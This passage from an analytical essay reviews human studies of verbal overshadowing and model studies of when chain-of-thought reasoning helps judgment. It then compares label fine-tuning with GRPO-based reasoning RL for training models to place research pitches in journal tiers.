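The interference account implies that describing should do most harm to people who can perceive more than they can describe. Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested this in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, which Chin and Schooler summarise. Participants tasted a wine, then either described it or did another task, and finally tried to pick it out from among other wines. Some did not drink wine, some drank it but had no training, and some were professionals or had attended wine seminars.

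Only the people who drank wine but had no training did worse after describing the wine. They had learned to taste differences that they didn't have the words to describe. The trained tasters could describe what they noticed, and the people who did not drink wine noticed little that they could misdescribe.

People choose whether to study wine, so the three groups may have differed in other ways. *Perceptual and conceptual expertise mediate the verbal overshadowing effect in a training paradigm* (Melcher and Schooler, 2004) avoided this problem by assigning people to different kinds of training in recognising mushrooms. Some learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye, and others learned concepts they could put into words. Describing a mushroom harmed recognition in the people with perceptual training and improved it in those with conceptual training.

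Training that gives people suitable words may therefore turn the harm into a benefit. Alternatively, people with conceptual training may already have been inspecting the mushrooms part by part, so describing the mushrooms did not change how they looked at them. On either interpretation, putting a perception into words does not always do harm.

The experts whose verdicts a language model might learn from could resemble either the untrained wine drinkers or the trained tasters. The chick sexers were like the untrained drinkers, with long practice and almost no vocabulary for what they saw. Journal editors and reviewers are more like the trained tasters because they spend much of their working lives writing about the strengths and weaknesses of papers, though they could still lack words for exactly what makes an idea promising. None of these experiments tested people judging research in their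 own field, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

The effect of putting thoughts into words also depends on the task. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) asked people to talk through their thinking while solving insight problems and analytic problems. Insight problems resist step-by-step analysis and usually require a new way of seeing the question, while analytic problems can be solved by working through the steps. Chin and Schooler report that talking made people worse at solving insight problems but not analytic ones.

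In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one. The intuitive task was to predict how much other people would like a set of advertisements, and the analytic task was to estimate uncertain facts, such as the length of the Amazon.

That pattern seems to support premise 2, since predicting an advertisement's popularity is fairly similar to predicting how a field will receive an idea. It also shows why the premise cannot hold for every judgment. Judging a research pitch probably involves both kinds of work. An editor may sense that a question is fresh, but she can also reason about whether the proposed comparison would answer it.

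Reporting thoughts also differs from explaining them. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four sixes, twenty-four, carry two", speaking the words already in her mind. Someone who explains must also say why she took each step, which requires new thinking. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) separated the two in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently.

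Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.03. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and both practices made people slower.

These averages are hard to reconcile with a broad version of premise 2. They do not refute the jam and poster studies, in which people explained a preference before stating it, or the face studies, in which people described something they had seen earlier. Fox, Ericsson and Best looked at talking *during* a task, and many of the tasks were problems with correct answers. Explaining a step in such a problem may expose a mistake, a check that is missing when people explain why they like a Monet.

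Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification Effects on the Judgment of Analogy*, offer a partial explanation for the mixed results. Explaining a situation can help by giving more weight to its relevant aspects, but much research shows that it can also do harm. In their experiments, people judged how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs shared a deeper structure, and others only superficial details such as names and places. People who listed reasons for their ratings rated all the pairs as better matches and were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones.

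Many of these findings fit a pattern in which giving reasons makes people rely more on the features they can name. Performance improves when those features matter most to the task, as in an analytic problem, and suffers when they are only the most obvious ones. This would also explain why training in the right concepts helped with mushrooms. It does not explain every result, since describing a car gives a person no misleading information about a face.

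### Looking for the rule while learning

The main experiments on rule-seeking use artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for arranging letters. A simple grammar might allow a T, then any number of Ss, then an X, so TSX and TSSSX would be grammatical but TXS would not. The grammars in the experiments have several branches and loops, so that people cannot easily work out the rules from a few dozen strings.

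Reber (1976), in *Implicit Learning of Synthetic Languages*, asked two groups to memorise the same grammatical strings. He told only one group that the strings followed rules and that finding the rules would help. Both groups then judged whether new strings were grammatical. The people who had looked for rules took longer to memorise the strings and judged the new ones less accurately. They also seemed to have settled on the wrong rules.

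This is the closest human parallel to the case for training on labels alone, because it concerns learning and both groups saw the same examples. But the result has not been reliable. In *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) found no difference between people who memorised and people who looked for rules. Reber himself, with three colleagues, reported in *On the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Modes in the Learning of a Complex Rule Structure* (1980) that looking for rules helped when the strings were arranged to make their structure easy to see. Looking for rules apparently does harm when people are likely to settle on a wrong one.

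Researchers also disagree about what the memorisers learn. People typically classify about 65% of new strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and Reber took this as a sign that they had unconsciously absorbed the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed a simpler explanation, that people consciously remember which pairs of letters tend to occur together. In one experiment, some people studied whole grammatical strings and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups' judgments of new strings did not differ. In another experiment, people had more trouble rejecting an ungrammatical string if all its letter pairs were permissible but in the wrong places.

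If memorisers rely on letter pairs, they have learned an approximate rule that works for many test strings, not a tacit grammar that words could disturb. In *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, a later reply to Reber and another critic, Perruchet and Pacteau add that asking people only to memorise does not guarantee that they learn automatically. Some tests replace the familiar letters with new ones, and success on these may require more abstract knowledge, but people might work out the abstract pattern deliberately during the test.

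The people who looked for rules in Reber's study also differ from a model in reasoning RL. They studied only grammatical strings and got no feedback on their guesses, so they could keep a wrong rule until the test. In reasoning RL, the reward would count against such a rule. Reber's result is a reason to worry about forming rules without feedback, which is not what happens in reasoning RL.

### Telling people the rule

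Premise 2 addresses instruction least, but the case for labels depends on how well explanations teach. If a short explanation teaches more than many examples, written reasoning should be good training material, even if giving reasons on the spot disturbs an expert's own judgment.

In their 1980 paper, Reber and three colleagues explained the structure of the grammar to people who also studied examples, and varied when the explanation came. It helped most at the beginning, presumably because people who already knew what to look for got more out of the examples that followed. The chick-sexing instructions also helped novices.

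Both cases depend on having a correct rule to teach. The experimenters wrote the grammar themselves, and Biederman and Shiffrar had found a cue that worked for most chicks. An explanation based on an irrelevant feature could easily mislead learners, and the poster study suggests that people give such explanations when asked to explain a judgment. But these studies provide no evidence that examples teach better than a good rule.

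### A verdict on premise 2

Premise 2 is true of some people on some tasks, soon after certain kinds of verbalising. The strongest evidence comes from face recognition. Describing someone after a delay and just before a lineup reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, perhaps partly because it made witnesses more cautious. The evidence on preferences is weaker and comes from small samples of students. It suggests that asking people for reasons can mislead them when they know little about what they are judging and its attractions are hard to name. Thinking aloud is generally harmless, and explaining often improves people's work on problems where analysis helps.

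The premise therefore adds to the doubts about training a model on experts' written reasons. An expert explaining why a pitch is "limited" may overstate whatever was easiest to put into words, and a model that imitates the explanation would learn the same overemphasis. The risk is greatest when the expert lacks a good vocabulary for the judgment. Experiments on human learning have not settled whether looking for rules does harm, but they favour instruction when the rule is sound.

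## When reasoning before answering helps a model's judgment

Premise 3 is that reasoning before answering either doesn't improve a language model's tacit judgment or makes it worse. The simplest test is to give one model the same cases twice, asking for a direct answer the first time and a chain of thought before the answer the second time. Nobody trains the model in between, so any consistent gap in accuracy comes from the reasoning or from the wording of the prompt that asked for it.

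Users can get an ordinary model to reason before answering by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers have trained newer models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length by default, and some of these let users turn reasoning off or set how much effort to spend. The debate began with two studies from 2024 that relied almost entirely on such instructions to get models to reason.

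### The equals sign

For *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, scores averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

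They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and saw the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on one set of school mathematics problems, but results on common sense and reading comprehension barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in either their text or the model's response.

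A problem with an equals sign usually requires calculation. Sprague and colleagues split such problems into planning, such as turning a story about apples into equations, and execution, such as solving the equations. Reasoning helped mainly with execution, and results were better still when a separate program solved the equations. Writing out the steps helps because the model can use each intermediate result in the next step.

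Judging a research pitch involves little calculation, so these results seem to favour premise 3. But the survey covered few judgments of quality, and the results on those were mixed. Reasoning brought a large gain on one private dataset of dialogue ratings and none in two papers on essay scoring. A near-zero average can also result from gains on some tasks cancelling losses on others.

### Six tasks borrowed from psychology

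In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which chain of thought makes models perform worse. They adapted six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse after verbal thinking. They expected chain of thought to do harm only where the cause of the human failure also applies to models. For example, faces are hard for both people and models to describe in words, but models do not share people's limited working memory. Chain of thought did harm in three of the six tasks.

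In the first, an artificial grammar, the model saw 15 strings that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Asking for reasoning cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 87.5% to 64.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 70.7% to 62.7%. Of the eight models tested both ways, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose accuracy. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason. Those are different models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

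Liu and colleagues made each ungrammatical string by changing one letter of a grammatical one. This will often create a letter pair that never occurs in the examples. Direct answers may therefore have depended on whether the letter pairs were familiar, the same shortcut that Perruchet and Pacteau suspected in people.

In the second task, models that accept images had to match a face to one of five candidates. All the faces in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so the easiest features to describe were no help. All six models scored lower with reasoning. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% for GPT-4o and from 44.0% to 29.6% for Claude 3 Opus. One of the six drops was small enough to be chance, and the two weakest models did worse than guessing with or without reasoning.

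In the third task, a model repeatedly sorted ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess, until it completed a pass without a mistake. One feature gave the right class for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could get all ten right by memorising each colour's class. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stalled at about eight out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give. The model did learn from labels in this task, but it did so by rereading them in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

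The other three tasks did not reproduce the human result.

| Task | Effect of chain of thought on models | Explanation from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | Mixed: on one dataset GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68% | Most models were close to guessing without reasoning, and reasoning helps with logic |
| Judging how much water would make two tilted glasses spill at the same angle | No detectable change | People do better by imagining the movement, and models have no experience of movement to draw on |
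| Choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features | Mostly gains: Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices | People must rely on memory, but a model can reread the features |

The apartment task may not be a mismatch, since the large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues did not find the effect in people that the task is based on. Liu and colleagues concede that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever causes the harm in people. In the version published in 2025, they call the effects on these tasks mixed.

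On a conference poster, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues and found that reasoning reduced performance more often, and by more, in their own set. Psychology is therefore a useful guide to where reasoning can fail, but the comparison cannot show how often it fails in general, because Liu and colleagues chose their tasks to find failures.

In the three tasks where reasoning hurt performance, the decisive evidence was hard to put into words, or the model followed a neat rule instead. This resembles the explanation for the poster experiment, that people who gave reasons relied on features they could easily name. But the tasks don't isolate tacit judgment, because the experimenters wrote the grammars and vehicle labels and could state both in full.

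### Irony, sarcasm and shades of emotion

Later studies include models trained to reason, and tasks closer to taste. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested nine models on five classification tasks. Two were objective (identifying the topic of a news story and the kind of answer a question calls for), and three were subjective (judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether a tweet is ironic, and whether a tweet is sarcastic). The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights every class equally, however common it is.

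For the five large models, moving from a direct answer to a long chain of thought raised the score by an average of 5.1 points on sarcasm, 2.4 on irony, 1.4 on news topics, 0.3 on sentiment and 0.1 on question types. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more when a task is subjective. This is almost the reverse of premise 3, because most readers who recognise sarcasm in a tweet would struggle to state a rule for recognising it.

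Some results don't fit this conclusion, however. Sentiment counts as a subjective task, but its scores barely changed, probably because direct answers already scored about 95. The effect of reasoning also varied among the large models. On sarcasm, Kimi-K2 gained 12.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost a little. On irony, Qwen3-Max lost 3.5 points.

Smaller models varied even more. A short chain of thought lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at detecting sarcasm in tweets from 62.1% to 52.2% and raised Qwen3-8B's from 32.0% to 53.0%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B did worse than chance on this yes-or-no question, which suggests that it gave one of the two answers far too often. Reasoning may have corrected that habit without making the model much better at telling sarcastic tweets from sincere ones. The eyewitness experiments similarly left it unclear whether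 describing a face changes witnesses' memory or only how cautious they are.

*Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) looked at sentiment in more detail. Its most striking result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points lower on film reviews than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. The loss disappeared when the prompt included labelled examples. Because R1 and V3 are different models, a fairer test comes from seven models that can switch thinking on and off. Huang and Wang compared the two modes on three datasets, once without examples in the prompt and once with the number of examples that worked best for each mode, which gives 14 comparisons for each dataset.

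When the model had to choose among 27 emotions, thinking before answering did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons, with an average gain of about four points. Huang and Wang explain that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing subtle cues in the context. On film reviews, which were either positive or negative, thinking did better in 9 of 14, but no difference exceeded 2.2 points. On product reviews with five ratings from strongly negative to strongly positive, it did better in only 6.

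The five ratings are the closest to a journal tier because both are ordered scales. Without examples, the effect of thinking ranged from a loss of 10.2 points for one small model to a gain of 12.2 for Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to reason with reinforcement learning. With examples in the prompt, thinking lowered scores by an average of three points across the seven models. Magistral's gain became a loss of 0.9 points, apparently because the labelled examples had already given it much of the benefit of thinking.

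Huang and Wang argue that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of classes grows. The results from their switchable models don't quite support this, since thinking did worst with five classes, not with two. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of classes may not be what matters.

### Following other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested it in nine models on three sets of questions. This is a different team from the one that trained models on journal tiers. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, ran with reasoning both on and off, which allows a direct comparison.

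| Questions | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested beliefs in a story (HiToM) | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Mental states in a conversation (ToMATO) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| A broad range of social situations (ToMBench) | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

The broad set comes closest to everyday social sense. One of its questions is why one child smiles at another while they watch other children play. People answer such questions easily without a rule, and reasoning improved both models' answers.

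The nested-belief questions are nearly the opposite. In these stories, characters move an object around and sometimes deceive one another, and the hardest questions ask where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. Anyone patient enough can solve them by keeping a list. Yet more reasoning caused some of the largest drops in accuracy on these questions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. On the other two sets, the setting made almost no difference.

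Nanxu Gong and colleagues attribute such losses to overlong deliberation, but some may have a simpler cause, the limit on output length. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the nested-belief questions cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly that length, so some of those responses may have been cut off. In another test, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It scored 70.6%, well above its scores with direct answers and with unrestricted reasoning.

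The answer format mattered too. These questions normally come with up to 15 possible answers, and the reasoning models tended to search the list for an option they could justify. When the list was removed, Qwen3-8B scored 62.9% with reasoning and 51.0% without it, which reverses the order in the table. Asking a model to pick one of four journal tiers also gives it a list, so reasoning could go wrong there in the same way.

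*BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, reports similar results. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant. It hurt on some wording tricks and simple physics questions, where the model sometimes had the right answer at first and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

### More accurate and too sure

Accuracy counts every case equally, but some judges must avoid one kind of mistake above all. A program that screens messages for dangerous requests will annoy many users if it blocks even a few per cent of the harmless ones. Its owner therefore sets a strict threshold for blocking and measures recall, the share of dangerous messages the program still catches.

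*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and recall on two tasks, spotting unsafe messages and spotting answers that their source documents do not support. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, by up to 11.1 points in fine-tuned models. But at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe messages, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones with reasoning and 40.0% without.

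To find out why, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability that the model gave to "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. False alarms generally showed the same rise. After reasoning, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Raising the threshold then helps little, because the false alarms get probabilities as high as the correct detections do.

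Such a model sorts cases into two groups well but ranks the cases within each group poorly. This could matter a lot for research ideas, because a funder who can support one proposal in a hundred has to pick the best of those that look strong.

Reasoning sometimes helped. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at the same strict threshold. It made few false alarms on that dataset in the first place. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%, so direct and reasoned answers contained somewhat different information.

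### Research proposals

The most relevant test of premise 3 is also the strongest evidence against it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. AI safety research looks for ways to prevent harm from AI systems. The quality of a proposal is hard to check because much of that harm lies in the future.

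Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen verdicts on an estimated 77% of these pairs.

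Claude Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort, the highest result of any model in the study. In a harder version, where the model scored each proposal without seeing the other, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 46% to 58%. These gains suggest that written reasoning can improve a model's research taste.

The evidence is thin, though. With 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the ranges for 48% and 60% overlap. Fable 5 judged the same pairs at every level of effort, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those ranges suggest. But the harder version also used those pairs, so it is not an independent test. Baig and colleagues also charted four other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none improved with effort in both versions. Because only one of the five models did, luck is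 a more plausible explanation than it would be if that model had been picked in advance. Low effort is also not quite the same as answering directly.

Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the instructions told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered it. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals came from the same question.

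In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly. Their written justifications appeared to rest on the question in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. How well a proposal answers a question is easy to put into words, like what is funny about a cat photograph. But Fable 5 still did best at maximum effort.

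Labelled examples did not reliably help either. When Baig and colleagues put past verdicts in the prompt, only some models improved. The models' justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Because this experiment only tested examples in a prompt, it doesn't show what fine-tuning on many more of them would achieve.

### Beyond "only mathematics"

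Later results on sarcasm, emotions and social situations don't fit the common summary that reasoning helps only with mathematics, though it was a fair description of the average in 2024. Premise 3 is a different claim, that reasoning stops helping when a judgment is tacit. Each comparison below uses the same model with more and less reasoning.

| Task | Can people state the rule they use? | Effect of reasoning |
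|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Yes | Gains of up to 66.9 points |
| Nested beliefs in a story | Yes | Qwen3-8B lost 7.7 points and Qwen3-32B gained 9.4 |
| Artificial grammar | Learners usually cannot, though the experimenter can | Losses of up to 23.1 points |
| Matching faces | No | Losses of up to 14.4 points |
| Choosing among 27 emotions | Only in part | Gains in 12 of 14 comparisons |
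| Sarcasm | Only in part | Average gain of 5.1 points in five large models |
| Safety research proposals | Only in part | One model in five gained in both versions |

Tacitness predicts the results poorly. Some judgments that people cannot fully explain improved with reasoning, and some puzzles with explicit rules got worse.

Reasoning before answering helps when a model can write down relevant considerations that it would not properly take into account if it answered directly. Mathematics is the extreme case. Reasoning often helps with detecting sarcasm too, because the model can write out what a tweet literally means and what its author probably thinks, then compare the two. It adds little where direct answers are already nearly perfect. It does harm when the model relies on what it has written instead of better evidence, for example when it follows a rule that works for 80% of vehicles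 instead of the correct labels in the prompt. Even when reasoning improves accuracy, it can make the model too confident in its wrong answers.

This account is easier to apply after an experiment than before one, because nobody can be certain in advance which considerations a model will write down. It also does not explain why a long chain of thought helped Kimi-K2 with irony and hurt Qwen3-Max. A developer who wants to know whether reasoning helps a particular model judge research pitches has to test that model on them.

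### Why this does not settle how to train

Such a test might show that a model places pitches like the one about video gaming less accurately when it reasons first. That result would apply to the reasons the model writes now, such as that an unusual topic makes a pitch exceptional, and training could change those reasons. DeepSeek kept the same instruction to reason throughout its training run, and its model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose about fivefold.

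A gain from reasoning at answer time would not show that reasoning RL is the better training method either, because label-only fine-tuning might teach the model to give the better verdict without writing anything first. The product ratings hint at this, since a few labelled examples in the prompt were enough to eliminate Magistral's gain from thinking.

A model with reasoning switched off has still been trained to reason. Qwen3's reasoning and non-reasoning modes share the same weights, so earlier training on reasoning may have improved its direct answers. Comparing the modes therefore shows which one to use with Qwen3, but not how good its direct answers would have been if the developers had trained it on labels alone.

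Results from reasoning at answer time give some indication of where reasoning RL would start. Reward encourages reasoning only where it already helps, so if reasoning makes judgments worse on average, that is a bad sign for the method. It does not rule the method out, because GRPO can still favour the better chains of thought if some kinds lead to the right tier more often than others.

### A verdict on premise 3

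Premise 3 is false as a general claim about tacit judgment. Reasoning helped most models tell similar emotions apart, helped several of the strongest ones recognise sarcasm, and improved both Qwen3 models' answers about everyday social situations. The weaker claim that reasoning gives no dependable benefit outside calculation and logic still holds. Reasoning can help one model and hurt another on the same task, and the average gain is usually a few points.

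The least secure part of the premise is the comparison it makes between people and models with the word "likewise". Chain of thought made models worse at face matching and grammar learning, roughly as verbalising sometimes does with people, and possibly for similar reasons. Other losses have causes that the human experiments do not suggest, such as a search through the answer options or, possibly, a limit on response length. The best evidence on research judgment itself comes from 92 pairs of proposals, on which reasoning seems to have helped one model and gave four others no consistent benefit. That is too little evidence to support an argument for or against labels.

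## What a label teaches and what a rewarded chain of thought teaches

Reasoning that hurts a model's judgment before training might help afterward, depending on what the training encourages. Label-only fine-tuning and reasoning RL adjust the weights to raise different quantities, and the difference matters most when cases are hard or verdicts are noisy.

### Climbing log P or climbing P

In label-only fine-tuning, the training program lowers a number called the loss:

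loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* is the pitch, *y* is its label, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives that label after reading the pitch. If the model gives "limited" a probability of 0.25, the loss on the gaming pitch is 1.39, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Gong and colleagues used this loss for their journal-tier models.

In reasoning RL, the model writes a chain of thought *z* before the label, and many different chains can lead to the same label. The total probability of the right label, *P*, adds them all up:

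*P* = the sum, over every chain *z* the model might write, of *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Suppose the model writes about how narrow the question is 30% of the time, and then answers "limited" with probability 0.6. The other 70% of the time it writes about how novel the topic is, and then answers "limited" with probability 0.1. *P* is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. Training can raise *P* by making chains about narrowness more common, or by making "limited" more likely after either kind of chain.

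Because the reward is either 1 or 0, its average is exactly *P*, so reasoning RL climbs *P*. Label-only fine-tuning climbs log *P*, where *P* is simply the probability of the right direct answer. On any single pitch the two goals agree, because both are best served when *P* is 1. They differ in how they divide the training effort among pitches. The gradient of a quantity is the direction and size of the weight changes that raise it fastest, and by ordinary calculus

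gradient of log *P* = (1 ÷ *P*) × gradient of *P*.

A pitch therefore counts 20 times as much under log *P* as under *P* when its right label has a probability of 0.05, but only 1.1 times as much when that probability is 0.9. Larger steps would not make up the difference, because the factor varies from pitch to pitch.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two objectives raise the raw score behind the right label's probability *p*. Training on labels maximizes log *p*, whose gradient with respect to that score is 1 − *p*. Training on rewards maximizes *p*, whose gradient is *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.05, the gradients are 0.95 and about 0.05, so a model that is confidently wrong learns much more from a label than from a reward.

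*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect on a task with no reasoning at all. The researchers trained an image classifier from a low initial success rate, using either the label loss or a 0/1 reward for naming the right class. The classifier improved steadily with the label loss but showed no meaningful improvement with the reward, even with many attempts per image. They then changed the reinforcement learning update to divide by the number of successful attempts instead of the number of all attempts, which makes it approximate the gradient of log *P*. With enough attempts, this version performed nearly as well as the label loss. A reward can therefore work less well than labels for reasons unrelated to words, although a model making a four-way choice starts from a much higher success rate than this classifier did.

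Extra weight on hard cases does not always help. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the factor 1/*P* makes a model overfit to rare examples, and they cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability. When they trained a small Qwen model on worked mathematics solutions, this change raised its average gain from 2.1 points to 15.7. Li and colleagues found that the better objective depends on what the model already knows. Maximizing *p* worked better in mathematics, where models already gave the training text high probability, while maximizing log *p* worked better on unfamiliar puzzles. The two performed about equally on medical questions.

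These experiments used long texts, so they are only a rough guide to one-word labels. Models start out poor at placing research pitches, which favours log *P*. But a pitch may look hard because its label came about by chance, and log *P* gives that pitch extra weight too.

### GRPO, step by step

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a judge to predict which of two papers would be cited more. Applying the same procedure to eight attempts at the gaming pitch, two of them successful, takes four steps.

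1. **Sample a group.** The model writes the eight attempts.
2. **Score.** The two successes earn 1 each, and the six failures earn 0.
3. **Normalise.** The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. Each success now has a value, called its advantage, of +1.73, and each failure has −0.58.
4. **Update.** The program raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's advantage. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

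GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a shrewd point and an irrelevant one equally if both appear in a successful chain of thought.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each pitch counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives GRPO's weight on the gradient of *P* as 1/√(*P*(1 − *P*)), on average over large groups.

| Probability of the right label | Plain 0/1 reward | GRPO | Label loss |
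|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

GRPO gives hard pitches more weight than a plain reward does, but much less than the label loss does. It also gives extra weight to pitches that the model already places correctly almost every time.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pitch. When each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, this happens with probability

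*P*⁸ + (1 − *P*)⁸.

About 10% of groups give no signal when the success rate is 25%, rising to about 66% when it is 5%. Label-only fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because every pitch is labelled.

Such groups are common. In one run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in reward in 58.8% of training steps, and the share grew as training went on. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), where the model judges image quality, reports 15.8%.

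A model that guesses among four tiers succeeds about 25% of the time, so for research pitches the problem looks minor on average, but it may be worse for some tiers. Gong and colleagues report that leading models predict favourable tiers too often and bunch their verdicts in the middle. Such a model might answer "limited" on only 5% of its attempts at limited pitches, and it would then learn nothing from two-thirds of the groups of attempts at those pitches.

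*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more pitches until the batch is full. A trainer can also keep sampling the same pitch until it has produced both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(*P*(1 − *P*)) − 1 attempts on average, which is about 4 at a success rate of 25% and 20 at 5%. On the image-quality task, resampling removed the uniform groups and improved results slightly, but needed 87% more attempts and made training about 40% slower.

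### Lucky guesses

When a model guesses among four equally common tiers, about two chains in every group of eight earn a reward regardless of their quality. These chance rewards should mostly cancel out over many pitches, but they add noise that obscures any real difference between good and bad reasoning.

Suppose a model must choose among four journal tiers. Half of its chains are careful and reach the right tier 40% of the time, while the other half are careless and reach it 25% of the time, by chance. Careless chains then make up 38% of the rewarded ones. If the answer were instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, and careful chains still succeeded 40% of the time, careless chains would make up only about one in 400 of the rewarded ones. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes the same problem and notes that adding answer options makes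 lucky guesses rarer, but a hierarchy with four tiers has no more options to add.

Wrong labels make things worse because they reward bad chains of thought and penalise good ones, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics fell steadily as wrong labels increased, with no safe level. When every label was wrong, chains of thought on competition problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with clean ones. The models that fitted their training data fastest were generally the least robust. Neither result transfers easily to journal tiers, where reviewers who disagree are not simply making mistakes about a known answer.

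### When similar cases get different labels

Suppose 100 pitches are so alike that nobody could tell from the text which would do better. Journals placed 40 in "limited", 30 in "fair", 20 in "strong" and 10 in "exceptional". A model can only give every pitch the same four probabilities.

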